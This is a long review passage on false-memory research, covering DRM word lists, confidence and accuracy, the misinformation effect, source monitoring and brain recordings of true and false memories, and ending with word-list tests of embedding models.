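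In an early version that DeSoto describes, people studied the 6th to 20th most common words in each of ten categories, then took a test that also included the five most common. For each word, the researchers compared average confidence with the share of people who answered correctly. The correlation was 0.29 over all words and 0.70 for studied words. For the omitted common words it was −0.54, meaning that people tended to be more confident about the ones they more often got wrong. *Confidence and memory* (Roediger and DeSoto, 2014) later reported two experiments that also left the five most common words off the study lists. The correlation was again generally positive for studied words, but it was negative for omitted words under some methods of analysis.

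In DeSoto's first experiment, 44 students listened to ten words from each of 12 categories. They then judged whether they had heard each of 360 words: 120 studied words, 120 unstudied words from the same categories (the related lures) and 120 words from new categories. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| | Studied words | Related lures | Unrelated lures |
|---|---|---|---|
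| Correct answers | 73% | 61% | 90% |
| Mean confidence when right | 82.6 | 55.8 | 62.7 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 51.1 | 62.7 | 52.7 |
| Correlation across people | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Gamma within each person | 0.73 | −0.21 | 0.16 |

The correlation across people measures whether students who were more confident on average were also more accurate on average. For related lures, it did not differ reliably from zero. Gamma measures whether each student was more confident when right than when wrong. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, excluding ties, it is the share in which the right answer got the higher rating minus the share in which the wrong answer did. Gamma is therefore a rescaled AUROC. The gamma of −0.21 for related lures corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The gamma of 0.16 for unrelated lures was not reliably above zero.

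Part of the reversal comes from how the comparison is set up. The correct answer is "old" for a studied word and "new" for a lure. With words from the studied categories, students were more confident when they said "old" than when they said "new", which is enough to make gamma positive for studied words and negative for related lures. Among "old" answers, the average confidence rating was 82.6 for studied words and 62.7 for related lures, so confidence still helped distinguish the two. Similarity also matters, since with words from new categories students were, if anything, less confident when they said "old".

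*Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* (DeSoto and Roediger, 2014) reports two experiments in which confidence correlated positively with accuracy for studied words on three different measures. For unstudied words from the same categories, the correlations were zero or negative. DeSoto and Roediger attributed the negative correlations to the unstudied words' similarity to the studied ones and to the type of analysis. They advised caution about relying on confidence when people must choose among very similar events.

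An invented example shows how confidence can work well on a test as a whole and fail for related lures. Suppose a test contains 100 studied words, 80 unrelated new words and 20 related lures, and the person answers each with high or low confidence:

| Type of word | High confidence: right | High confidence: wrong | Low confidence: right | Low confidence: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 66 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
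| Unrelated | 57 | 1 | 17 | 5 |
| Related lures | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All words | 126 | 14 | 36 | 24 |

Across all words, the person is right on 90% of high-confidence answers and 60% of the rest. On related lures, the person is right on 25% of high-confidence answers and 63% of the rest. Rechecking every low-confidence answer would find only 3 of the 12 errors on related lures, compared with 21 of the 26 errors on other words.

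The mix of words on the test also affects how often a confident "old" answer is right. In the example, 66 of the 76 confident "old" answers are right, or 87%. On a test with only 100 studied words and 100 related lures, the same person would give 66 correct and 45 incorrect confident "old" answers, so only 59% would be right. In DeSoto's data, answers with the highest confidence were right about 80% of the time when the choice was between studied words and related lures.

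This helps explain why psychologists have disagreed about whether to trust confident witnesses. Roediger, Wixted and Desoto, in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, review several methods of measuring the relationship between confidence and accuracy and find that it can be positive, zero or negative. Tekin, DeSoto and colleagues (2021), in *Applying confidence accuracy characteristic plots to old/new recognition memory experiments*, use a method from eyewitness research that plots accuracy at each level of confidence. They report that high confidence has gone with high accuracy in every study of adults who saw an unbiased lineup. The results for lures are compatible with this because a DRM list resembles a biased lineup, in which the police have deliberately included someone who looks more like the witness's general impression of the culprit than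 the culprit does.

DRM lures also seem to be an extreme case. Students in the first 1995 experiment accepted 84% of them and were usually sure, whereas people in DeSoto's experiment accepted 39% of related lures, with moderate confidence on average. Results differed again when Smith and colleagues tested recall of category words, where people's confidence in the words they recalled was unrelated to whether they had recalled them falsely.

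### How much the lists differ

A figure such as "people recall the lure 40% of the time" depends heavily on the choice of lists. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found large differences between them, although experimenters had designed every list to produce this error. For some lists, 60% or more of the subjects made the error. Mak and colleagues reproduce earlier recall figures for the 20 lists they used, ranging from 65% for "window" and 61% for "sleep" to 37% for "spider" and 35% for "foot". The average is about 50%, but these lists are all fairly effective, and including less effective ones like "butterfly" would lower it.

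Two experiments with different lists can therefore report very different error rates even if their participants have equally good memories. The differences between lists also help researchers test theories, because predicting which lists will cause errors is harder than predicting only that people will make them.

### A large recent test

The 1995 experiments tested a total of 66 people, all students at one university. Researchers have since repeated the result many times. Coane and colleagues list versions in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Chinese and Japanese, and note that the error occurs in all age groups and reappears when the same people take part again.

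The 2023 sleep study by Mak and colleagues is useful because it was large and was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. Earlier sleep experiments had typically tested fewer than 30 people per group and had reached conflicting results. Mak and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 25 online and kept data from 488 of the 534 who finished. Each word appeared for one second, and participants later had ten minutes to type every word they could remember from the 20 short lists.

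The participants clearly produced lures. The statistical test for this compared the number of lures with zero, which is a weak test because the number cannot be negative. A comparison with lures from lists the participants had not seen would have been stricter. As a rough comparison, the groups tested immediately typed about five other wrong words per person, and those could have been any words in English.

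Those other wrong words complicated the result about sleep. The researchers had expected the time of day to make no difference, but people tested in the evening typed more wrong words than people tested in the morning, even without a delay. After 12 hours, people who had been awake all day typed an average of 10.1, and people who had slept typed 6.8. The researchers had planned to adjust the analysis if this happened, and the finding that sleep increased false recall of lures depends on that adjustment. They also excluded anyone in the sleep group who had slept badly or for less than six hours, so the result applies only to people who had slept reasonably well. The study provides stronger evidence that the illusion survives short lists and unsupervised testing than that sleep affects it.

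### From word lists to life events

Roediger and McDermott published their study during a public debate over whether some forms of therapy had led patients to "recover" memories of abuse that never happened. They wrote that their results had no direct bearing on that debate. They expected critics to dismiss an experiment that used word lists and students, but argued that these features made the result more impressive. The students were practised at memorising, knew a test was coming and took it within minutes. If people make confident errors under those conditions, they might make more when they aren't trying to remember and nobody can check.

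The argument has some force, but it leaves out how DRM lists make errors easier. Experimenters choose a dozen or more words that are all associated with one missing word, and everyday events are seldom arranged like that. The error is also small. A person who falsely remembers "sleep" adds a common word to a list that it fits perfectly, and the mistake doesn't matter to them. A false memory of an assault would involve a whole episode with people, places and consequences, and it would have to fit with everything else the person knows about their life. Error rates from word lists therefore can't be applied to such events.

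A person's score on DRM lists is also at most a weak guide to whether they will form other kinds of false memories. Psychologists can also produce memory errors by giving people misleading information after an event, or by making unknown names seem famous. DeSoto points out that these procedures look similar but the errors seem to arise in different ways. Someone who often wrongly recognizes "sleep" may have strong word associations, may remember the speaker's voice poorly, or may need little evidence to call a word "old". Not all of these would make them more likely to believe a false suggestion about their past.

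Roediger and McDermott argued that vivid details in a person's account of an event do not prove that it happened. The word-list experiments support this, because people reported remembering words that the recordings show they never heard.

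## Experiments with misleading information after an event

In some experiments, people see an event, the experimenter then gives them a wrong detail about it, and they later report that detail as part of what they saw. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and they have argued for decades about whether the wrong detail damages the original memory or only competes with it. In word-list experiments, by contrast, people who wrongly remember "sleep" supply the word themselves.

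In these experiments, people first watch an event, usually as slides or a film. They then read or hear something about it that includes a false detail, and finally take a test on what they saw.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides of a red Datsun that turns at an intersection and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign. This question mentioned a stop sign for half the students and a yield sign for the rest, so some read about a sign they had not seen. Because the question was about a passing car, they had little reason to check the sign. Twenty minutes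 later, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before.

Students picked the correct sign 75% of the time when the question had named the right sign and 41% of the time when it had named the wrong one. This gap combines the help from a correct reminder with the harm from a false one. A smaller experiment in the same paper separated the two effects by including 30 students whose question mentioned only an intersection. Of these, 63% chose correctly, compared with 70% after a correct question and 43% after a misleading one, so most of the difference came from the harm.

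Students who have forgotten the sign should guess right about half the time. A score below 50% means that the question led some students to choose the wrong sign. In a third experiment, with 648 students, this effect was stronger when the misleading question came just before the test. Averaged over delays from 20 minutes to a week, 46% of students were right if they read the question straight after the slides, and 31.5% if they read it just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggested that a memory is easier to alter once it has weakened. But a question read just before the test is also fresher in memory, which could produce the same pattern without altering the memory of the slides.

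The effect is well established. The replication project FORRT catalogues repeated studies, and its entry for the 1978 paper *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory* lists a successful replication by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025, in which misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

Misleading questions can also come from a machine. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Samantha Chan and colleagues had 200 people watch a video of a crime, then questioned some of them through a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot produced more false memories than a written questionnaire did. One possible reason is that a chatbot can agree with a wrong answer, so the person encounters the false detail twice. The experiment tested people's memories, so its results aren't evidence about how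 language models make their own errors.

### What the original test cannot show

Elizabeth Loftus argued in the 1970s that the false detail could alter the stored memory, replacing the stop sign with a yield sign. The 1978 paper did not rule out that both signs remain in memory and people recall the newer one. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the false detail might not have impaired the original memory at all.

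To illustrate their argument, suppose that 50 of every 100 people remember the stop sign, and the other 50 never noticed it or have forgotten it. Without misleading information, those 50 guess, and 25 guess correctly, so 75 people are right.

Now suppose 100 similar people get the misleading question. Of the 50 who don't remember the stop sign, 30 remember reading about a yield sign and choose it, and the other 20 guess, 10 of them correctly. Of the 50 who do remember the stop sign, 10 also remember the questionnaire, trust it over their own memory, and choose the yield sign. That leaves 40 + 10 = 50 people right, so accuracy has fallen by 25 points even though the question erased nobody's memory of the stop sign. If the question had erased that memory in those 10 people, they would still have chosen the yield sign, and the total would again be 50.

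McCloskey and Zaragoza's solution was to take the misleading option off the test. Their participants saw slides of a repairman in an office, who used, for example, a hammer. A text then called the tool a screwdriver. On the modified test, people chose between a hammer and a wrench, which nobody had shown or mentioned. Applied to the traffic signs, this gives:

| Invented example: number right out of 100 | Stop sign or yield sign | Stop sign or a new sign |
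|---|---|---|
| No misleading question | 75 | 75 |
| Misled, all memories intact | 50 | 75 |
| Misled, 10 of 50 memories erased | 50 | 70 |

In six experiments with the modified test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between misled and control items. Average accuracy across the experiments was 71.5% for misled items and 74.5% for control items. When they used the original test with the same materials, they found the usual large effect.

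Loftus's group had already tried to rule out the possibility that people knowingly deferred to the questionnaire. After the test, they told students that a question might have misled them, and asked which sign they had seen and which sign the question had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12%) said they had seen one sign and read about the other. But even among the 13 misled students who had chosen correctly, only 31% could report both signs accurately. Most students evidently couldn't remember what the questionnaire had mentioned, so their failure to report a conflict is weak evidence about whether they still remembered the slide.

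The 1978 paper also tested whether students had noticed the sign at all. Ninety students saw the slides and then filled in a diagram of the scene. When the diagram included a car near the intersection, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew the correct sign. Some of the others may have remembered the sign without drawing it, but the result is consistent with McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument, which requires that many students had no memory of the sign that could be altered.

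### What the modified test can miss

In the table, erasing one memory in five lowers the score on the modified test by only five points, because half of the people who lose the memory guess correctly. If each person answered one question of this kind, an experiment would need about 1,250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A non-significant result from a much smaller experiment therefore does not rule out a fair amount of memory loss.

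Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, made this objection and described a more sensitive test, in which people spread probability points over four options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and each of the three other tools 10, while someone with no idea would give each tool 25. William Benzing used this method in an undergraduate thesis and found that misled people performed worse even when the misleading tool was not an option, though the effect was much smaller than on the original test. Loftus and colleagues accepted that people who had never stored the original detail probably accounted for a substantial part of the usual effect.

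A person can also pass the modified test without remembering the original item. Someone who is sure that there was no wrench will choose the hammer by elimination. A weakened memory of the hammer may also be enough for someone to choose it over an unfamiliar item, even if they would not choose it over the misleading one. Misled people can be as accurate as controls on the modified test but slower to answer, which suggests that the false detail interferes in a way that accuracy scores don't measure.

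By the early 1990s, enough studies had used the modified test that their results could be combined. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, collected 44 usable comparisons. Only 14 had shown a significant effect on their own. Across all 44, accuracy was 71.7% for misled items and 75.8% for control items, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Accuracy was lower for misled items in 30 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties.

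On a two-option test, a four-point gap in scores reflects a loss about twice as large, because people who can't remember an item still guess correctly half the time. If people either remember the item or guess, these scores mean that about 52% remembered the control items and 43% the misled ones. On that assumption, misleading information left people unable to use about one in six of the memories they could otherwise have used.

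The loss varied between experiments. In Payne and colleagues' table, it averages about 7 points when the test came at least a day after the event, and under 3 points when the whole experiment took place in one session. All seven one-session comparisons with a significant effect came from one researcher, Carla Chandler. The experiments with long delays also had better scores for control items, so it is hard to tell whether the delay mattered or whether misleading information can lower scores only when people remember the event reasonably well. Researchers may also have been reluctant to publish results in which misled people did better, which would inflate the average.

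### Testing each item separately

Any test that makes people choose between two items cannot separately measure what they know about each. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, therefore asked about the items one at a time. They showed McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides to 72 students. One slide included a soft-drink can, such as Coke, and another included a magazine. A written account then named the wrong brand for one of the two, such as 7-Up, and used a neutral phrase for the other. The students later judged 32 statements true or false, including separate statements about the original brand, the misleading brand and a new third brand.

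| Share of students who said they had seen it | When not misled | When misled |
|---|---|---|
| Original brand (Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| Brand named in the text (7-Up) | | 62% |
| New brand (Sunkist) | 24% | 24% |

If accepting the new brand counts as a false alarm, d′ for the original brand falls from about 1.1 to 0.5 when students are misled. Misled students were no worse at rejecting the new brand, which helps explain the results of the modified test. They could often tell that Sunkist had not been there even if they were unsure about Coke.

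McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested in reply that some students might remember only the 7-Up, assume there was just one can, and therefore reject Coke. Tversky and Tuchin answered that the office was cluttered enough for several cans. They also pointed to an experiment by Robert Belli, published the same year, in which people answered only one question about each item, so they had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Belli's misled participants also recognised the original items substantially less often.

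The results for the new brand also count against this explanation. Students who reasoned that the only can was a 7-Up should have rejected Sunkist too, so misled students should have rejected it more often than other students, but they didn't. A few students may still have reasoned this way, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 22 points.

When misled, 19% of students said that they had seen both the original brand and the one from the text. They made up nearly half of those who recognised the original. For these students, at least, the false detail had not replaced the true one.

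Misled students in this experiment were, on average, more confident in their errors than in their correct answers. On a five-point scale, they gave 3.6 when they wrongly accepted the brand from the text, 3.0 when they correctly rejected it, and 3.2 when they correctly accepted the brand they had seen. Students who had not been misled gave 3.8 when they correctly recognised the original brand and 2.7 when they failed to. In DeSoto's experiment with word categories, people who said "old" were more confident about studied words than about related lures. Among the misled students here, the order was reversed, so a check that accepted only confident "yes" answers would have tended to keep the errors. The false detail may have left the stronger memory because the text had named the brand outright and more recently, whereas the real can was one object on a crowded desk. The students in the 1978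 experiment who read the misleading question just before the test were also surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

### Mistaking what one read for what one saw

A person who answers "yes" to 7-Up may believe that they saw it, or may know that they read it and assume that the text was accurate. In 1990 Stephen Lindsay separated these cases by telling people, before the test, that nothing in the account they had heard after the event was a correct answer and that they should not report anything from it. Psychologists call this an opposition test, because remembering that a detail came from the account gives people a reason to leave it out instead of a reason to report it. Only someone who had lost track of the source should still report the detail.

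Lindsay also varied how easily people could tell the account from the event. In the difficult condition, they heard the misleading account soon after the slides, in the same voice that had accompanied them. In the easy condition, they heard it two days later, in a different voice and shortly before the test. People in the difficult condition still reported many of the false details as things they had seen. Since they were trying to exclude those details, neither obedience nor trust in the account can explain the errors. People in the easy condition mostly left the false details out.

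The source monitoring framework predicts this result, because memories that share a voice and a time are harder to tell apart. The experiment also separates source monitoring from activation, which word-list experiments do not, because the experimenter gives every participant the detail.

Lindsay also found that misleading information made people worse at recalling the original details, even in the easy condition. Source confusion doesn't explain this, because they were keeping the two sources apart. The false detail may have come to mind first and blocked the search for the true one. Some people may also have recalled both details, been unsure which belonged to the account, and withheld both. Either way, recall can fall even if the original detail is still in memory.

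In 1994, Zaragoza and Sean Lane asked people more directly where each item had come from. Participants sometimes said they remembered seeing things that had appeared only in the misleading material. They made this error more often when the false detail came in questions about the event than when they read it in a narrative. Answering a question makes a person picture the scene again, which may give the false detail some of the visual quality of something they saw.

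The 1978 paper contains an early version of this idea. In its last experiment, students saw skis leaning against a tree and then read about a shovel. They resisted the suggestion better than students usually resisted the wrong traffic sign. Loftus and colleagues proposed that people all imagine much the same stop sign, so the image matches the test slide, while the shovel a person imagines is unlikely to match the one shown.

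### Memories that combine two sources

Under both replacement and coexistence, the two details stay separate, but people sometimes report a mixture. In an experiment Loftus published in 1977, people saw a green car drive past an accident, and some later read that it was blue. Everyone then picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips. Those who had read "blue" tended to choose blue or a bluish green. They could not have reported a mixture on a test that offered only green and some new colour.

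Blends of this kind are hard to interpret because a person who remembers both "green" and "blue" could simply pick a colour in between when asked to choose. Loftus and colleagues doubted this explanation because people defended their blended memories with strong conviction. That conviction may show that they weren't consciously compromising, but it can't show that a single blended memory existed before the test, since people are also convinced they heard words that were never presented.

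People can also combine parts of two things in memory without any misleading message. Mark Reinitz and colleagues reported these memory-conjunction errors in 1992. People studied items, including faces, and later claimed to recognise new items assembled from parts of different studied ones. With words, someone might study "snowball" and "fireman" and then remember "snowman". They would remember both halves correctly but forget which went with which. Anne Treisman and her colleagues found a similar error in perception, where people who briefly saw a red T and a green P sometimes reported a green T.

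Conjunction errors are easy to explain if the mind stores features separately from the links between them. They would also occur if people added up how familiar the parts seemed, as in the global matching models. On that view, people accept "snowman" because "snow" and "man" are both familiar, without anything fusing in memory.

### Coexistence and overwriting

The strongest evidence for coexistence comes from the students who accepted both brands, because they show that a false detail can enter memory while the true one remains available. Source confusion is also well supported, since people in Lindsay's difficult condition reported false details that they were trying to exclude. The combined results from the modified test show that misleading information also makes some original details harder to retrieve, by a modest amount on average. McCloskey and Zaragoza were therefore right that much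 of the original effect doesn't require damage to memory, but probably wrong that there is no impairment at all.

No experiment has established that misleading information overwrites the original memory. Behavioural tests can measure how much access a person has lost, but they can't distinguish an erased memory from one that no cue can retrieve. If a misled person later recovered the stop sign after a better cue, this would show that the memory had survived. If they never recovered it, a defender of coexistence could always say that nobody had found the right cue. The 1978 paper acknowledged this problem, and Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar proposed studying when people come to believe in altered memories instead of trying to determine what remains in storage.

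## Brain recordings of true and false memories

People who falsely remember "sleep" are often about as sure of it as they are of words they heard. Their brains might still respond differently to true and false memories, in which case a recording could reveal an error that the person can't detect. Most researchers looking for such a difference have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures the signal in each.

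### Sensory reactivation

The main reason to expect a difference is the sensory reactivation hypothesis, which Schacter and Slotnick set out in their 2004 review, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Memory Distortion*. It holds that remembering an event revives some of the brain activity that occurred when the person perceived it. If people heard "tired" but not "sleep", areas that process sound should therefore be more active when they correctly recognise "tired" than when they falsely recognise "sleep". The source monitoring framework similarly assumes that memories of real events contain more perceptual detail than false memories do.

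*False memories in forensic psychology* (2024) describes an early experiment that seemed to support the idea. In 1996, Schacter and colleagues measured blood flow in the brain while people took a test on word lists they had heard. True and false recognition both increased blood flow in much the same frontal, parietal and temporal regions, but an area on the left side involved in hearing was more active for true recognition. Later experiments suggested that this difference depended on the format of the test.

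Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false*, suspected that the earlier lists gave people too little perceptual detail to recall because a single voice read every word. They showed 12 students a videotape in which a man and a woman took turns reading lists of 14 words, and asked the students to remember who said what. In the scanner, the students answered "old" to 88% of studied words, 80% of related lures and 12% of unrelated words.

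The researchers then compared the studied words and lures that students had called "old", looking mainly at the medial temporal lobe, which is essential for remembering events. The hippocampus was equally active for both, and more active than for unrelated new words. The nearby left parahippocampal gyrus was more active for studied words than for lures, and no more active for lures than for unrelated new words. Cabeza and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus had recovered the meaning of the words and the parahippocampal gyrus had recovered how they looked and sounded. This could explain why people are convinced they remember lures but rate those memories lower for sensory detail. But the experiment didn't measure how much sensory detail students recalled, and Cabeza and colleagues acknowledged that some other difference between studied words and lures could have produced the result.

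### Information that people do not use

Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, looked for reactivation in the visual system, where anatomists know the order of the processing stages fairly well. They analysed data from 12 students who had studied families of nine similar abstract shapes. Each family alternated between the left and right of the screen. The test contained studied shapes, new members of the same families and unrelated shapes.

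Students called 64% of studied shapes, 56% of related shapes and 26% of unrelated shapes "old", so d′ between studied and related shapes was only about 0.2. They said they were sure at similar rates for studied and related shapes (48% and 46%), and they chose the correct side of the screen at similar rates too (74% and 73%). For a related shape, the correct side was the one where its family had appeared.

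Early visual areas, which handle the first stages of vision in the cortex, were more active during true than false recognition. Later visual areas, which respond to whole objects, were active during both. If the students had been able to use the activity in the early areas, they should have rejected most of the related shapes.

The early areas were also active for studied shapes that students had wrongly called "new". The activity was therefore a sign that the shape had appeared before, whether or not the student remembered it, which may explain why students couldn't use it. Slotnick and Schacter attributed the activity to priming, a change in the brain's response to a repeated stimulus that doesn't require conscious memory. The later areas were more active when students recognised a studied shape than when they missed it. A second experiment with 12 other students produced the same difference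 between early and later areas.

On average, then, the recordings contained information about the past that people weren't using. But this probably depended on showing them exactly the same shape again. In earlier experiments, people studied pictures but saw only words at the test, and early visual areas showed no reactivation. The need for an identical image limits the finding's practical use, because an investigator who has the exact image a witness saw would seldom need a brain scan to establish what was in it.

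### Equally confident, for different reasons

People are usually surer of their correct answers than of their errors, so a difference between true and false memories in a brain scan may only reflect a difference in confidence. To address this, Kim and Cabeza (2007), in *Trusting Our Memories*, had participants read short lists of words from categories and then rate their confidence during a recognition test. When participants correctly recognised a word, high confidence went with more activity in the medial temporal lobe. When they falsely recognised one, high confidence went with more activity in frontal and parietal regions. Kim and Cabeza concluded that confident true and false memories clearly differ in the brain.

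The participants may have been confident for different reasons. In *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026) reanalysed the confidence ratings by plotting how often people accepted lures against how often they accepted unrelated new words at each confidence level. If people vividly "recollect" some lures, the curve starts above zero even at the strictest cut-off. If lures only feel more familiar than other new words, the curve starts at zero and bows upwards. In these data, estimated false recollection was close to zero and the d′ for false familiarity was 0.53.

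People in this experiment therefore seem to have accepted lures mainly because the lures felt familiar. The difference Kim and Cabeza found may not extend to lures that people say they remember, which were common in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment.

### Overlapping patterns in the temporal pole

The experiments described so far compared how active a region was. *Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories* (Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues, 2016) instead compared patterns of activity across voxels, to test whether people are more likely to falsely remember "cold" if the brain represents "cold" and the words on its list in similar ways.

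They scanned 18 people who read the words from 40 four-word lists, together with the 40 lures, and judged whether each word had more to do with manmade or natural things. For every list, the researchers estimated one pattern for the lure and another for the four list words combined. They then calculated the correlation between the two patterns. Suppose five voxels have the values 2, −1, 0, 1 and −2 for "cold", and 1, −1, 1, 1 and −2 for its list. The correlation is 0.89. Any two words produce somewhat similar patterns, so the researchers subtracted the lure's average correlation with the other 39 lists:

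overlap = r(lure, own list) − average r(lure, other lists)

If that average were 0.30 in the example, the overlap would be 0.59.

Chadwick and colleagues repeated this calculation in small spheres throughout the brain. They looked for places where the lists with more overlap had also produced more false recognition in other people, according to published norms. The only such place was in the left temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe.

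To estimate the strength of the relationship fairly, the researchers chose the best 200 voxels using 17 people, measured overlap in the person they had left out, and repeated this for each person. The correlation with the published rates was 0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variation between lists. On average, only about 26 of the 200 voxels lay in the temporal pole as a standard atlas defines it, so the correlation is weaker evidence about the temporal pole than it first appears. Backward associative strength correlated more strongly with false recall in the 55 lists described earlier, so a word-association questionnaire may predict which lists cause errors at least as well as brain scans do.

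The scans also contained some information specific to each person. All 18 people had taken a memory test on the same lists at least three weeks earlier. Each person's overlap scores predicted their own confident errors better than they predicted other people's, even after adjusting for how misleading each list is in general. This makes it less likely that the scans only measured how related the words are for everyone. But even the correlations with people's own errors were small, averaging at most about 0.15.

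Overlap in the temporal pole also predicted how well people remembered the words that were on the lists. High overlap suggests that a list has a strong common meaning, which helps people remember its words and also leads them to remember the lure. It therefore doesn't show that a memory is false. And since the participants were reading words in the scanner, not trying to remember them, the recordings contain no false memories.

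The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the overlap causes the errors. Chadwick and colleagues cite two experiments in which stimulating the brain through the skull reduced false memories. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Anterior Temporal Lobe Does Not Modulate False Recognition* (2021), a weak current over the right side had no effect. That doesn't rule out a role for the left side, where Chadwick and colleagues found the overlap.

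### Electrical activity at the scalp

Blood oxygen changes over seconds, which is too slow to separate the steps of a recognition decision. Electrodes on the scalp can track the brain's electrical activity by the millisecond. Researchers average the recordings over many test words to get an event-related potential, the typical response to one kind of word. Recognised words usually produce a more positive voltage than new words do, in three successive periods.

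Cadavid and Beato (2016), in *Memory Distortion and Its Avoidance*, compared lures that people accepted with lures they correctly rejected. True recognition produced all three effects:

| Time after the word appears | Location on the head | Usual interpretation | Lures called "old" | Lures called "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300–500 ms | Front | Familiarity | Same as true recognition | Similar to lures called "old" |
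| 500–800 ms | Left parietal | Recollection | Same as true recognition | No effect |
| From about 800 ms | Right front | Monitoring | Same as true recognition | Less positive than lures called "old" |

The recordings therefore matched what people said rather than what they had studied. Cadavid and Beato took the parietal effect as evidence that people seem to recollect the lures they accept, as the activation-monitoring account predicts. Fuzzy-trace theory can also accommodate the result, through phantom recollection.

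Earlier experiments disagreed about all three effects. In some, only true recognition produced the parietal effect, which suggested that the effect might distinguish true memories from false ones. One reason for the disagreement may be that a standard list has just one lure, so researchers had few responses to average. Cadavid and Beato used three lures per list, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.7 for the same number of lists, because the ratio grows with the square root of the number of responses. Their result deserves more weight than results from experiments with few lures, but it isn't conclusive.

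### Which results hold up

Brain recordings have shown similarity between true and false memories more consistently than any particular difference. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) quotes a review that found "considerable overlap" between the two when lures share the gist of the studied items, and it describes support for sensory reactivation as mixed. *False memories in forensic psychology* is more positive, reporting that several studies have linked sensory areas mainly to true memories. Both descriptions are compatible with a sensory difference that appears only when the original event left distinctive perceptual detail and the test brings it back.

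Findings in the medial temporal lobe have been less consistent. A few experiments, including one by Cabeza and colleagues, have found activity there that distinguishes true from false memories, but most have not.

According to *Disentangling False Memories* (2025), Kurkela and Dennis combined 28 fMRI studies of false memory in 2016. They looked for places where the brain coordinates reported by the studies clustered more than expected by chance. In *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories*, Lentoor (2023) names three regions that are more active for false than for true retrieval: the left precentral gyrus, the medial superior frontal gyrus and the left inferior parietal cortex. These regions roughly fit Kim and Cabeza's result. But *Retrieval, Monitoring, and Control Processes* (2013) reports no region that was more active for wrong answers than for right ones, even though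 the study used a scanner with an unusually strong magnet.

False memories can also revive real perceptual activity from the wrong event. In *Reinstatement of item-specific contextual details during retrieval supports recombination-related false memories* (2021), people combined two related events to work out how they were connected. The more their brain activity resembled activity linked to the context of the wrong event, the more often they later confused details of the two. Lentoor cites similar findings that a false memory can revive activity from when the person encountered misleading information. A test based only on sensory reactivation would count such memories as true.

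### Sorting single memories

A court would want to know whether a witness's particular memory is true. *How to tell if a particular memory is true or false* (Bernstein and Loftus, 2009) highlights the gap between that question and research that compares groups of memories. The gap can be large. Suppose activity in some brain region is 0.2 standard deviations higher for true memories than for false ones, and researchers record 50 of each from 12 people. If the effect is the same in everyone, the average difference will be about 3.5 times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a real difference. But the AUROC for single memories would be 0.56, and if half the memories were true, the best cut-off would classify 54% of them correctly. Classifying 90% correctly would require a difference of about 2.6 standard deviations.

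Researchers can't solve this by testing the same memory 50 times, because after the first test the person really has seen the word "sleep". They could use more of the recording than the activity of one region. *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories* describes recordings from the hippocampus as people recalled words aloud. The activity just before a person spoke differed between correct and false recalls, and a decoder could predict which context the next word belonged to. This is closer to judging single memories, but a decoder that predicts better than chance could still often be wrong about a particular witness.

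A convincing test would train a classifier on some people and apply it to single memories from others, using only answers given with equal confidence. It would also include lures that people claim to recollect, since those are the errors people don't notice themselves.

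## Word lists and source judgements given to machines

Experiments with people can't easily show whether similarity of meaning alone would produce false recognition, because researchers can't switch off everything else a person does in a memory test. They can test this with a program that only compares words by meaning. These programs do accept lures such as "sleep", though the rate depends heavily on the similarity cut-off. Language models usually reject the lure when the list is in their prompt, but some accept it once researchers remove the part of the model's memory that holds the individual words.

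### Recognition by similarity alone

An embedding model turns a word or sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that gives it a position in space. After training, texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Search programs use these vectors to find relevant documents, even ones that share no words with the query.

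Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, applied an embedding model called BGE-large to the 24 lists from Roediger and McDermott's work. Their program counted a test word as recognised if its similarity to the stored list was above a threshold. At the threshold they used, 0.82, the program rejected every unrelated word but accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%).

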